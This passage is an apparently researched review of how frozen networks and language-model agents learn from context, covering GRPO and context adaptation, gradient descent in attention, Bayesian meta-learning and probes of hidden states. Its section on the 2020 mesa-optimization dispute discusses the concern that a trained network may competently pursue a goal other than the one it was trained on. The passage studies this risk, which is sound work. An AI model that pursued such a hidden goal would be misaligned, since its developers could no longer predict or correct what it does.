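A "task" here is a single job, and jobs in the same environment share hidden facts, such as how the database is organised. The lifetime is therefore the whole stream of jobs in one environment.

The agent was scored on each task before it learned from it. It made 16 attempts at each new task in parallel, and only these counted towards its score. It then learned from the attempts and their outcomes, made at least one more round of attempts at the same task, this time unscored, and learned from those too before moving on. A higher score therefore had to come from experience with earlier tasks. Mirtaheri and colleagues ran every method on the same five random orders of tasks.

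To adapt through context, the agent kept complete records of past attempts in its input. The most successful rule for keeping records allowed at most one successful attempt per task and stopped adding records once the space was full. To adapt through weights, Mirtaheri and colleagues trained a small set of additional weights, called an adapter, with either GRPO or SDPO. GRPO is a policy-gradient method that compares each attempt's reward with the average reward in its round. SDPO trains the model to imitate the predictions it makes when it can also see a successful attempt or feedback on a failure.

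| Percentage of attempts that succeeded | Code | Apps | Laboratory | Database | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 13.4 | 57.7 | 15.6 | 28.5 | 28.8 |
| SDPO alone | 16.8 | 44.8 | 19.2 | 27.8 | 27.1 |
| GRPO alone | 21.8 | 61.3 | 31.8 | 33.1 | 37.0 |
| Context alone | 33.4 | 78.2 | 53.2 | 32.7 | 49.4 |
| Context and SDPO | 35.2 | 76.8 | 50.2 | 30.6 | 48.2 |
| Context and GRPO | 37.6 | 74.5 | 58.1 | 36.3 | 51.6 |

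Context alone raised mean success by 20.6 percentage points, and GRPO alone raised it by 8.2. Adding GRPO to the best context policy raised it by another 2.2 points, which is small relative to standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3. The stronger evidence for combining them is that GRPO raised the mean under all four context policies that Mirtaheri and colleagues tried, including by 6.3 points under one policy, where it helped in all 20 combinations of environment and task order.

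The experiment favours learning from context in some ways. The streams were short, and GRPO gets no learning signal from a round in which all 16 attempts earn the same reward, whereas one successful record in the context shows the agent a whole procedure. On the database, which had about twice as many tasks as the other environments, GRPO alone did about as well as context alone. The weight-update methods used a single learning rate, and SDPO received more attempts than GRPO but took fewer gradient steps. The results therefore compare complete methods at one scale, and longer streams could change the ranking.

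The context could also hold only 75,776 tokens of past experience. When the agent kept both successes and failures and dropped the oldest records first, the context held records of an average of only 6.4 of the 21 earlier coding tasks by the start of the last task.

### Faster work and skipped checks

With past attempts in its context, the agent spent fewer steps looking things up. In the app environment, it almost stopped searching the documentation because it could copy working procedures from earlier records. But it also skipped checks that the current task required. On the database, it increasingly submitted an answer without running any exploratory queries.

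Adding GRPO restored much of the checking, though the agent still looked up less. One task was to split a $119 electricity bill between four people. In one attempt with context alone, the agent asked each roommate for $31.25 and stopped. In an attempt that added GRPO, it calculated the correct share, $29.75, and read back its requests before submitting. Over 16 attempts at this task with each method, adding GRPO raised the number of successes from 10 to 16 and the share of attempts with a final check from 6% to 44%.

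More checking does not always bring success. In another example, the agent with GRPO alone queried the database in every attempt and the agent with context alone never did, yet both failed all 16 attempts. Mirtaheri and colleagues say their observations do not establish what caused the gains. Finding the cause would take an experiment that forces or blocks the checks.

For some of the combined agents, they also tested the adapted weights without the stored context, and the stored context with the original weights. For one agent on the coding tasks, the full combination succeeded in 43.8% of attempts, the adapted weights alone in 32.1% and the context alone in 23.6%. The agent had already seen these tasks, so the scores may partly reflect memorised solutions. But the same comparison on new tasks would suit any agent that changes both its weights and its context, because it separates what the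 weights have learned from what the context holds.

### Gradient descent inside a frozen network

A network with fixed weights can still approximate gradient descent in its activations, as Cotter and Conwell showed for recurrent networks. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed how a single attention layer can carry out one step of gradient descent.

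Take a linear model that predicts y as Wx, and start with W = 0. One step of gradient descent on the squared error over N examples changes W to

W = (η/N) Σ yᵢxᵢᵀ,

so the prediction for a new input x is

Wx = (η/N) Σ yᵢ(xᵢ · x).

The right-hand side also has the form of attention. An attention layer compares the new input with each stored example, here through the product xᵢ · x, and adds up the examples' values, here yᵢ, weighted by how well they match. For instance, suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the new input is 3 and η = 0.4. Gradient descent gives W = 0.2 × (2 + 8) = 2 and predicts 6. Without computing W, attention weights the outputs 2 and 4 by the matches 3 and 6 and also predicts 0.2 × (6 + 24) = 6.

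The construction uses linear attention, which omits the softmax that ordinary transformers apply to attention scores. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on random regression problems, without specifying that it should use gradient descent. Its predictions were almost the same as those from one gradient descent step. Its error matched that of the gradient step, even on inputs of a different scale from those in training. Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent because they had learned to correct for the shape of the error surface.

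Kaneko and Baldwin extend the idea to examples with scores. In their construction, attention adds each earlier output to the hidden state in proportion to its score, which corresponds to REINFORCE under simplifying conditions. With η = 0.1 and one win on A, such a layer raises the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.525, as the gradient learner did at the start of this section. A frozen network that runs this rule can therefore learn as slowly as a gradient learner.

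### The evidence on pretrained language models

These constructions prove that transformers can carry out gradient descent. It is a separate question whether a language model trained on ordinary text does so. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argue that much of the earlier work answers only the first question, and raise several objections:

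- The earlier experiments trained networks on sequences of regression examples, which is not how language models learn.
- The hand-built layer needs key and query matrices that are more than 99.99% zeros at the size of LLaMA-7B, and the real matrices are far less sparse.
- The construction divides by the number of examples, N, but a fixed weight cannot know N in advance.
- Gradient descent on a whole batch gives the same result in any order, while a language model's answers depend on the order of its examples.

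The second and third objections are weaker than they look. Von Oswald and colleagues point out that only certain products of the matrices matter, so less sparse matrices can produce the same result. Ordinary softmax attention also divides by a total that grows as examples are added, which could take the place of N. The objection about order is stronger because it rules out batch gradient descent, but it doesn't rule out a version that processes examples one at a time. Shen and colleagues therefore also compared LLaMA-7B with two such methods, and the model was still much more sensitive to order than they were.

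Shen and colleagues also gave LLaMA-7B up to eight examples of a text classification task, either in its context or as data for fine-tuning. The two methods produced different probabilities for the next word, and putting the examples in context usually gave higher accuracy. On news articles, fine-tuning on eight examples reached an accuracy of 0.42, and it took 512 examples to reach 0.69. These differences count against the claim that learning from context works like fine-tuning the whole model. They don't rule out gradient descent on some small model inside the network, because the researchers could test only a few possible locations for that model. They conclude that the equivalence remains an open hypothesis.

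Later work has not settled it. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, prove that the effect of a context on a transformer block is the same as that of a change to the block's weights. Let a be the attention layer's output without the context, a_C its output with the context, and W the weights of the next layer. Then the change

ΔW = W(a_C − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

makes the block without the context give the same output as the original block with it, since (W + ΔW)a = Wa_C. The network never computes ΔW. The result holds for any context and even for an untrained network, so it cannot show by itself that the network is learning. ΔW also depends on the input being processed, so in general no single change to the weights can replace the context exactly.

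Dherin and colleagues write the successive changes as steps of gradient descent, but they acknowledge that one can write any sequence of additions this way. For example, each result moves the logarithm of the counting agent's odds up or down by 2.2. One can call this a gradient step on a loss invented for the purpose, but doing so reveals nothing new about the agent. The experiments by Dherin and colleagues are more informative. In transformers trained on regression, the implied changes reduced the error much as real fine-tuning did and pointed in similar directions. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the mathematics to more realistic transformers but leaves the analysis of models trained on language to future work.

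Even in simple settings, gradient descent is one of several candidate explanations for in-context learning. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) reviews proofs that one gradient step is the best a single linear attention layer can do on normally distributed inputs. If each position can attend only to earlier ones, as in a language model, the same construction takes steps of constant size and may never reach the best solution. *The Alchemy of Thought* (2026) finds that in-context learning resembles both gradient descent and a nearest-neighbour method, which copies the answers of the most similar examples. It also cites evidence that transformers use faster optimisation methods than gradient descent.

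*The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) describes work by Hill and colleagues in which transformers trained on regression failed when the distribution of prompts changed. A network that computed the least-squares solution should have coped with the change, but one that took a single gradient step might not have. In the example above, doubling all the inputs and outputs leaves the correct W at 2, but a step with the same learning rate now gives W = 8. Failure under a shift is therefore stronger evidence against least squares than against gradient descent with a fixed learning rate.

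Kaneko and Baldwin tested five pretrained models on reading and mathematics problems. Putting earlier answers and their scores in the context raised the probability of the higher-scoring answers most, with rank correlations between 0.49 and 0.74. Shuffling the scores reduced the correlations to about zero. This is good evidence that the models used the scores, but weak evidence for policy gradients in particular, because any sensible method of learning from scores would favour the better answers.

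### Cases on the boundary

The phrase "fast weights" has two meanings. In the survey by Huisman and colleagues, it refers to task-specific parameters, which would include the adapted weights in MAML. The older meaning is a set of connections that a network rewrites as it runs. In a simple version, the network stores each item by adding the product of two vectors to a matrix, M ← M + vkᵀ, and reads it by computing Mq. Multiplying this out gives

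Mq = Σ vᵢ(kᵢ · q),

which is linear attention, an equivalence that von Oswald and colleagues build on. So one can describe the same network, with the same outputs, as reading a record with fixed weights or as changing a matrix of weights at every step.

Self-modifying networks make such a matrix their main memory. Chalvidal, Serre and VanRullen (2022), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Modifying Networks*, built an agent called MetODS whose matrix W changes at every step. In its simplest form, the rule is

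Wₜ = β₀Wₜ₋₁ + β₁ α ⊙ (vvᵀ),

where v encodes the observation, the last action and the last reward, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. Meta-training sets β₀, β₁ and the matrix α, which controls how easily each connection changes. At test time these stay fixed and W changes without any gradients. Although Chalvidal and colleagues call W "dynamic weights", it works as a hidden state, like the small network M in METTA.

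Test-time training usually means updating a model's weights by ordinary gradient descent during use. According to Mirtaheri and colleagues, most such methods train the model for one input, one task or a fixed set of them, and then reset it. They may train on the task's own examples, on similar examples retrieved from elsewhere, or on the answers the model gives most often. Other methods keep updating the model over a stream of inputs without ever resetting it.

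| System | What changes at test time | Update rule | Reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL² | Hidden vector | Learned | After each lifetime |
| MetODS | Matrix W | Learned, without gradients | After each lifetime |
| METTA | Small network M | Gradient descent on learned inputs | After each trial |
| MAML | The network's weights | Gradient descent from a learned starting point | After each task |
| GRPO in Mirtaheri and colleagues' study | Adapter weights | Gradient descent | None during the stream |

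A reset does not show which of these systems have frozen weights. MAML's adapted weights also depend only on a starting point and on what happened in the task. If that were enough to make them internal state, almost any learner would count as frozen if someone reset it afterwards.

A more useful criterion is whether the trained parameters that determine the update stay fixed. They do in RL², MetODS and METTA. MAML doesn't meet this criterion because each gradient step changes the weights that the gradient depends on. The GRPO agent doesn't meet it either. Its original weights never changed, but its adapter did, and the adapter affected both its actions and its later gradients. Comparing only the original weights with a saved copy would have missed this, so a check has to cover every trained parameter, including adapters.

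## Identifying the algorithm the frozen network runs

Two agents can make the same choice after every history and still compute it differently. Take the ten-pull slot machine from the first section. The best policy always pulls the arm that is more probably the good one, and at least three programs carry it out:

- A counter keeps a running total of the evidence, which takes one of 19 values.
- A recorder stores every pull and payout, and works through Bayes' rule from the beginning before each choice.
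- A table has 1,023 entries, one for each sequence of wins and losses that can precede a pull, and the program looks up the answer.

If all three programs break ties in the same way, they each earn 8.38 on average, so scores on this game can't tell them apart. Unusual conditions can separate the table from the other two. The table has no entry for an eleventh pull, and it goes wrong if the experimenter forces a pull that the agent would not have made, because its entries are valid only if the agent chose every arm itself. The counter and the recorder handle both changes, and telling those two apart requires looking at what they store. A builder needs to know which program a network runs because the program determines what the agent will do in untested conditions.

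### Why training should lead to Bayesian updating

Theory narrows the list of algorithms to test for. In *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) argue that a network with memory, trained on many tasks, comes to act as if it applied Bayes' rule, without being programmed to. Their simplest case is a coin of unknown bias. Each training sequence uses a new coin, whose probability of heads is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The network has to predict each toss from the earlier ones and is not given the bias.

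Consider all the training sequences that begin with heads. Coins biased towards heads produce more of these sequences, so the second toss in this group comes up heads two times in three. The network gets the lowest loss by predicting exactly that proportion, and 2/3 is also the answer that Bayes' rule gives. The same holds after any longer history. With ξ for the hidden fact, the next observation x in the training data follows

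P(x | history) = Σ P(ξ | history) P(x | ξ, history),

which is the Bayesian prediction. Drawing tasks at random does the Bayesian calculation, and the network only has to fit the result.

After n tosses with h heads, the best estimate of the probability that the next toss is heads is (h + 1)/(n + 2). The network therefore needs to store only the numbers of heads and tails. Ten tosses can produce 1,024 sequences but only 11 different counts. Ortega and colleagues trained an LSTM with 20 cells on this problem and plotted its memory states in two dimensions. The states formed a grid much like a grid of head and tail counts.

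An agent's actions influence the evidence it sees, so training has to improve its policy at the same time. According to Ortega and colleagues, a network trained to predict an expert's actions becomes a Thompson sampler, while one trained on total reward approaches the Bayes-optimal policy.

The argument assumes that the network can represent the best solution and that training finds it. It doesn't cover histories unlike those in training. Training also doesn't favor using fewer states, since a network that stores heads-tails and tails-heads as different states can predict just as well as one that merges them. The theory predicts the network's outputs, which would be the same whether the network counts heads and tails or records the whole sequence.

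### Comparing states as well as choices

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested the theory on 14 tasks whose optimal solutions could be calculated. Ten were prediction problems like the coin, and four were two-armed bandits. Each lifetime in training had 20 steps. The trained LSTMs' predictions and rewards were almost exactly the same as the Bayes-optimal agent's. In the illustrated examples, the networks also matched that agent closely over 30 steps, which a table of training histories could not do.

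To compare the computations, they borrowed the idea of simulation from computer science. One machine simulates another if every state of the second has a counterpart in the first, and the two give matching outputs and move to matching states after every input. The test runs as follows:

1. Feed both agents the same inputs. In a bandit, the network plays, and the Bayes-optimal agent receives the network's actions and rewards.
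2. Train a small translator network to turn one agent's internal states into the other's.
3. Measure how far the translated states are from the real ones.
4. Compute outputs from the translated states and compare them with the original agent's outputs.
5. Repeat the test in the other direction.

Translating the LSTM's states into the Bayes-optimal agent's worked very well, but translating in the other direction often produced noticeably different outputs. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the LSTMs keep more information than they need. With the coin, an LSTM may be in one state after heads-tails and another after tails-heads. Both translate into "one head, one tail", but that single state cannot translate back into two different ones. In that respect, the trained networks are closer to the recorder than to the counter.

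In the bandit tasks, the states of untrained LSTMs also translated well into Bayes-optimal ones. Mikulik and colleagues attribute this to a "reservoir effect". A large random network probably reaches a different state after every history, so it stores the whole history by accident, and the translator can work out the counts from that. Matching states alone are therefore weak evidence. The outputs have to match too, and the test should include an untrained copy of the network as a control.

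*Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on a wider range of tasks, using RL² and a predictive agent built much like VariBAD. In one task, an agent faces two doors, one hiding a treasure (reward +10) and the other a tiger (reward −100). It can also listen for a noisy clue, which gives a reward of −1. Opening a door has a positive expected reward only if the agent is at least 91% sure that it hides the treasure, so a good policy depends on how sure the agent is, as well as which door it thinks is more likely. The predictive agent's states were consistently closer to the Bayes-optimal ones, even on tasks where both agents had learned optimal policies. On harder tasks that required active information seeking, only the predictive agent learned the optimal policy.

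In the simulation test, the second machine can run any algorithm that the experimenter suspects the network runs. The algorithm doesn't have to be Bayes-optimal, so experimenters can also use the test when a task has no known optimal solution, as is the case for most tasks.

### Conditions that any Bayesian agent must meet

Some departures from Bayes' rule don't show up in the score. Lee and colleagues proved that a perfectly trained decision-pretrained transformer performs Thompson sampling, a kind of posterior sampling. In *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether transformers trained in practice do this. They derived two conditions that a posterior sampler must meet in a bandit with fixed odds.

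One requirement is that the order of pulls and payouts should not affect the action probabilities, because reordering them leaves the evidence unchanged. More generally, any two histories that agree in everything relevant to the arms' odds should give the same action probabilities.

The other is that the agent must not be able to predict which way its own beliefs will move. Suppose a Thompson sampler has won once on arm A of the slot machine, so it picks A with probability 0.9. If it imagines another pull of A, it expects a win with probability 0.82, which would raise the probability of picking A to 81/82. A loss would lower it to 0.5. The average over the two outcomes is

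0.82 × 81/82 + 0.18 × 0.5 = 0.9,

the same as before. A sequence whose expected next value always equals its present value is called a martingale.

The standard decision-pretrained transformer predicts actions but not rewards, so it cannot generate imagined results. Chen and colleagues built two variants that predict both. All three networks failed the order condition and its generalisation in every kind of bandit tested, and the two variants also failed the martingale condition. The networks failed even when their scores closely tracked those of Thompson sampling. Redesigning them to ignore order did not remove the violations.

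These failures rule out exact posterior sampling, but they don't show how far the networks depart from it or what they do instead, because a significance test can detect small departures as well as large ones. The order condition is still easy to check in any frozen agent by shuffling the history, keeping each action with its reward, and measuring the action probabilities again. It applies only where the facts stay fixed, because the order of the evidence matters when they change.

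### Looking for a belief state

Mikulik and colleagues compared whole machines. *What Is Going On Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* (Alver and Precup, 2021) indirectly tests the narrower question of whether the hidden state carries a belief about the current task. Alver and Precup trained an ordinary RL² agent and a second agent whose state they wiped after every trial. From the second trial on, they gave the wiped agent the task's identity. They reasoned that if the task's identity is enough to replace the missing memory, then it is what the ordinary agent's memory carries.

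The experiments used two environments, each with only two tasks. In one, a single arm of a two-armed bandit always gives a reward, and both agents averaged a total reward of 9.5 over ten pulls. In the other, the goal is at the left or right end of a corridor, and both agents averaged 15.5 steps. Both searched for the goal in the first trial and went straight to it in the second.

Alver and Precup conclude that the hidden state acts as a belief state, but their experiment supports a weaker claim. In both environments one trial reveals the task with certainty, so neither agent ever has to hold a graded belief. On the bandit, an agent that remembers only its last pull and whether it was rewarded also earns 9.5 on average, 0.5 from the first pull and 9 from the rest. The same experiment with reward probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 would be more informative if the wiped agent were given the correct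 probability of each task instead of the answer.

A more direct method is to train a decoder to read the belief from the hidden state. As Kuo and colleagues point out, this measures only a correlation. Because of the reservoir effect, a decoder can extract the belief from a network that never computed it. To show that the network uses the belief, an experimenter has to alter the hidden state only along the direction the decoder reads and check whether the agent's choice changes as the altered belief implies.

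### A task designed to detect planning

Neuroscientists distinguish two ways of learning to choose actions. A model-free learner records how much reward each action has brought and repeats the ones that worked. A model-based learner uses a model of its environment to predict the outcomes of its actions before choosing. The two-step task should show which method a person, animal or network is using.

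In Wang and colleagues' version, the agent starts each trial by choosing between two actions. Action 1 leads to place X with probability 0.75 and to place Y with probability 0.25. Action 2 reverses these probabilities. One place gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9, and the other does so with probability 0.1. Which place is better varies from lifetime to lifetime, but the transition probabilities never change.

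Suppose action 1 happens to lead to Y, and Y pays. A model-free learner repeats action 1 because it paid. A model-based learner switches to action 2, the more reliable route to Y. The two make different predictions whenever the last trial took the rare route:

| Last trial | Model-free choice | Model-based choice |
|---|---|---|
| Common route, paid | Repeat | Repeat |
| Common route, did not pay | Switch | Switch |
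| Rare route, paid | Repeat | Switch |
| Rare route, did not pay | Switch | Repeat |

Wang and colleagues trained their network with advantage actor-critic, a model-free algorithm, but its choices followed the pattern expected of a model-based one. This shows that the algorithm a network runs with frozen weights can differ from the one used to train it, though not that the network looks ahead.

A simple rule can reproduce every entry in the model-based column. The agent starts a count at zero, then treats payouts at X and failures at Y as evidence for X, and payouts at Y and failures at X as evidence for Y. It takes action 1 if the count favours X and action 2 if it favours Y. This rule doesn't use any prediction of where an action leads. Since the routes were the same in all the training tasks, training could store the link between "X is better" and "take action 1" as a habit.

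Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model-free system with a suitable representation of the state can produce this pattern, and they suspect that their network does so. Alver and Precup explain the pattern differently. They argue that an agent needs a model of the environment's behavior to update its beliefs correctly, so it should look model-based. But the counting rule produces correct belief updates with only the consequences of such a model built in.

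Swapping the routes only at test time may not distinguish the counting rule from an agent that looks ahead. The counting rule would keep taking the wrong action, but so would the agent that looks ahead if its model of the routes were stored in its frozen weights. A better design also varies the routes between lifetimes during training, so that the agent has to discover them. This makes a stored habit harder to use but doesn't rule it out, because with only two possible sets of routes an agent can learn one habit for each.

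### Opening the network

Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, looked for the algorithm inside a three-layer transformer that they trained in the same way as a decision-pretrained transformer. The network read a record produced by a fixed exploratory policy, so the experiment shows how the network uses evidence but not how it would gather it.

In one family of tasks, a reward is hidden in an open grid of 25 squares. In the other, it is hidden in a branching maze, which has seven levels and 127 positions at test time. The network receives a random list of ten numbers for each position. These numbers are new in every test task, so the network cannot recognise a place from training.

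In the grid, the network performed close to its best after seeing the reward once. Standard Q-learning did worse in both families, even when Fang and Rajan trained it to convergence on the same record. When the record contained only a roundabout route to the reward, the network still took a shortest path in more than 60% of tests, compared with 2% for a random policy. These paths often went through squares that the record did not include.

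Fang and Rajan then removed the rewards from the record. In the grid, the network still learned the layout of the environment from the moves alone, and its internal representations reflected that layout almost as accurately as before. In the branching maze, removing the rewards changed the representations more.

The next step was to check for the two standard kinds of algorithm. A model-free learner should have an internal estimate of the reward to expect from each position. In the grid, a decoder could read such an estimate, but the estimate matched straight-line distance to the goal better than the number of moves needed to reach it. In the maze, the estimate was accurate only within two or three steps of the reward, which is too short a range to guide the agent from farther away.

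We would expect a planner that works out its route at decision time to read the records of positions along the way. The network mostly read records from near its current position and near the goal, and it still chose correctly when Fang and Rajan blocked its access to the records in between.

What they found was a different method for each family. In the grid:

1. The network combines the recorded moves to give each position coordinates.
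2. In the second layer, it compares the coordinates of its current position with those of the goal and computes the direction between them.
3. It moves in that direction.

Decoders could read both the coordinates and the direction by the second layer. Fang and Rajan got stronger evidence by hiding the records near the current position or the goal, which harmed the choice only when they did it in the second layer, where the comparison seems to happen. One could also test this account by putting a wall across the grid, which should defeat the method because the straight line to the goal would run into it.

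The branching maze allows a different kind of shortcut. The best move is down a branch at only six of the 127 positions, those on the path from the root to the reward. From any other position except the goal, the best move is back towards the root. The network appears to trace the path from the reward back to the root and mark the records that lie on it. It then follows the path if it finds a marked record of its current position, and otherwise moves towards the root. In the last layer, the network needed only the records of its current position, and it chose worse moves when Fang and Rajan let it read only the unmarked ones.

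Fang and Rajan conclude that neither method is standard model-free or model-based learning. The network doesn't trace a path when it chooses, but it seems to have traced one earlier, while processing the record, and stored the result. One could reasonably call that planning in advance, so the conclusion depends on which stage one considers. Fang and Rajan also analysed only the best of five trained networks in detail, and both methods exploit features of these particular tasks.

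*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) did find planning in a recurrent network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The network was trained with model-free reinforcement learning, but the analysis identified activations that represent paths, a process that extends them into plans, and parts of a model of how moves change the puzzle. Decoders that earlier researchers had trained on the same network relied partly on activations that merely correlated with the plan. Altering what the decoders identified affected the network less than altering the path activations did.

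Planning and learning about a task are separate abilities, so evidence for one is not evidence for the other. A Sokoban player sees the whole puzzle from the start, so it can plan without learning anything new about its task, while the counting agent on the slot machine learns about its task without planning. Much of a well-known dispute was about the difference between these abilities.

### The 2020 dispute over mesa-optimization

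In 2020, Adam Scholl wrote on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, about the recurrent agents that DeepMind's neuroscience group had trained. Scholl drew on an interview with the group's head, Matt Botvinick, and on a 2018 paper that compared the agents with the brain's prefrontal cortex. The argument had four steps:

1. The agents kept improving after their weights were fixed, so the learning took place in their activations.
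2. Nobody had set out to build this inner learning algorithm. Botvinick's group said that it appears whenever a system has memory, reinforcement learning trains its weights, and its inputs come from a series of related tasks.
3. The result is therefore a fairly clear example of mesa-optimization.
4. So training probably has a strong tendency to produce mesa-optimization.

Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term "mesa-optimization" in 2019 for cases where a trained network itself optimises for something. The concern is that its goal may differ from the one it was trained on, and it may pursue that goal competently in situations its developers did not foresee.

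Rohin Shah accepted the first step, which a frozen evaluation with a wiped-memory control can settle for any particular agent. He objected that the result should not have surprised anyone. The best policy for a bandit has to depend on past payouts, because the agent cannot see which arm is better. Reinforcement learning tends to find good policies, so one should expect it to find a policy that depends on past payouts, just as one expects an agent trained on the video game Pong to respond to the position of the ball.

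Shah then argued that the third and fourth steps fail on either reading of "mesa-optimization". If the term means that the weights encode a search algorithm, the experiments provide almost no evidence of one, since they show only that the agent behaves well. If the term means that a trained policy can learn without gradient descent, any intelligent agent must be able to do that, so observing it should not change anyone's expectations. Hubinger agreed that the results were not evidence about the network's internal structure.

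Ortega and colleagues' theory, published the year before, supports Shah's claim that the result was predictable, and Mikulik and colleagues later confirmed the prediction on simple tasks. But reinforcement learning does not always find the policy the theory predicts. The Alchemy agents and most of Norman and Clune's bandit agents fell well short of it. Success on a difficult set of tasks is therefore evidence about what training can achieve, even if it is not evidence for or against search.

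One of Scholl's answers was that the researchers were experienced in machine learning and had still presented the finding as new. Shah conceded that this counted against calling the finding obvious, but experts' surprise is not evidence about what a network computes.

Only examining the inside of the network could settle whether it searches. The two-step task offered stronger evidence that it does, because the network seemed to look ahead. But the counting rule undermines that evidence, and Wang and colleagues suspected that their own network was not planning.

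Scholl also doubted that the maze agent of Duan and colleagues could find its targets quickly and reliably without something one could call searching. But an agent can search a maze by walking through it, without comparing routes internally. Fang and Rajan's grid network takes even efficient shortcuts to a known goal without such a comparison. Blocking parts of the maze agent's memory, as Fang and Rajan did with their network, would be a suitable way to test whether the agent compares routes.

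Scholl suggested that if the prefrontal cortex learns in the same way as these agents and also performs search, larger agents of this kind might come to search too. Experiments on small bandit agents cannot settle this prediction about future systems. The Sokoban network is more relevant because it shows that model-free training can produce internal planning. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* presents the network as proof that mesa-optimizers exist.

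### Search and control

Abram Demski responded by distinguishing two kinds of optimisation. A search process considers several possibilities and selects one. A control process, such as a thermostat, acts on each situation to move it towards a target, without comparing alternatives or getting a second try. The bandit agents could be pure controllers. The counter, for instance, adds or subtracts one after each pull and chooses the next arm by the sign of the total.

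Demski argued that a controller that learns could be a concern because it can adapt to new situations and act in ways its developers did not expect, even though controllers seem less worrying than searchers, which plan using a model of the world. The lamp-following agent from the section on reward, for example, can follow a misleading lamp to the bad arm without searching. Making the lamp conflict with the payouts tests what an agent pursues, and the test works the same way for searchers and controllers.

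Demski also doubted that improvement with frozen weights always deserves the name of learning, and used the weather as an example. Imagine a network that forecasts rain in a series of increasingly complicated worlds:

1. Rain always lasts exactly two days. The network learns this in training, and nobody would say that it learns anything afterwards.
2. Rain can last longer, and a rainy day makes another more likely. Say the chance of rain is 0.8 after a rainy day and 0.2 after a dry one. A single rainy day then raises the forecast from 0.2 to 0.8, which looks like learning from one example.
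3. The longer it has rained, the more likely the rain is to continue. The frozen network now predicts rain better and better as a wet spell goes on.
4. The pattern itself changes over time. Sometimes wet and dry days alternate, and sometimes they follow a longer cycle. To forecast well, the network has to work out which pattern currently holds.

In the second world, a table with two entries makes perfect forecasts. By the fourth, the network's model of the weather resembles a general learning algorithm, but there is no clear point along the way where modelling becomes learning. The mathematics of Ortega and colleagues doesn't provide one either, because the same formula gives the best forecast in all four worlds.

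### Locating a task or learning one

Demski asked whether a frozen network learns a new task at test time, acquiring something its weights did not contain, or only locates a known one. To locate a task is to use the evidence to identify which of the tasks stored in the weights the network is facing. Demski thought the difference mattered for safety, because training puts much tighter limits on what a network can do if it only locates tasks, but granted that the boundary is fuzzy.

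The counting agent only chooses between two possibilities, that A is the good arm or that B is. It does this even on a machine with unfamiliar odds, where it can settle permanently on the worse arm.

Testing a network on unfamiliar tasks, like the bandits on which algorithm distillation succeeded, can help show whether it learns a new task or locates it among tasks stored during training. Comparing the network with the Bayes-optimal agent on the training distribution won't distinguish the two, because the best learner and the best locator make the same choices on those tasks. A network that succeeds on unfamiliar tasks can do more than replay stored solutions, but if it has stored a broad enough family of tasks, it may succeed by locating the new task within that family.

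A network's internal representations can show which parts of a solution it had already learned in training. Fang and Rajan compared their network's representations across many test grids. Once the network had read enough of the record, it represented squares in the same position similarly across grids, even though they looked completely different. It seems to have fitted each new environment to a grid it had already learned, reusing the geometry that all the training tasks shared. But it had to learn at test time what each square looked like and where the reward was, because the weights could not have contained either.

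## Applying the tests to language-model agents

Each document a language model trains on is a new task. A novel, a tax form and a computer program each have hidden facts, such as who is narrating or what a variable stands for, and a model that infers these early predicts the rest better. In the terms used here, each document is a lifetime, the context window holds the internal state and pretraining is the outer loop. Lowering the prediction error favours weights that adapt to the context, by the same argument that Ortega and colleagues made about coins of unknown bias. Pretraining produces this inner loop without anyone programming it. Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, describe its algorithms as extracted from the training text and emerging at scale.

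In pretraining, unlike in RL², the model never chooses what it reads next. It constantly practices using evidence but can learn to collect it only by imitating people who do so in the text. Reinforcement learning after pretraining lets the model act, but it usually scores each attempt separately. Some recent methods score several attempts at one task together, which restores the lifetime objective of the earlier agents.

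### Prompted models on bandits

In 2024, Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested whether GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 would explore without being trained to. Their main bandit had five arms. One gave a reward with probability 0.6, and the others each did so with probability 0.4. Runs usually lasted 100 pulls, and the prompt described the game and listed the results so far. With only 10 or 20 runs per setting, average reward was too noisy to separate good strategies from bad ones, so they counted "suffix failures", runs in which the model never picks the best arm after a given point.

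GPT-4 with the plainest prompt had suffix failures in more than 60% of runs, even with 500 pulls. In some other settings, models spread their pulls almost evenly across the arms and never settled on one. The only combination of model and prompt that worked was GPT-4 with a hint to explore, a request to reason step by step, and a summary of each arm's pulls and average payout. Its reward was close to Thompson sampling's. The same prompt failed when the summary was replaced with the raw list of results.

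Ordinary code outside the model produced the summary, which served the same purpose as the counting agent's running total. The agent that passed was therefore GPT-4 plus that code, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4 alone can pass.

Some newer models also commit too early. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5, GPT-4 and Qwen2.5-7B delegate each of 50 arithmetic questions to one of two helpers, who answered correctly with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5. The models saw each helper's record. Over 30 runs, all three models tended to choose one helper almost every time, often the worse one.

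Some wrong choices are unavoidable, because even after each helper has answered 25 questions, the better one has more correct answers only about 72% of the time. But the models usually settled on a helper within the first few rounds, long before they could have had good evidence.

### What the names of the arms give away

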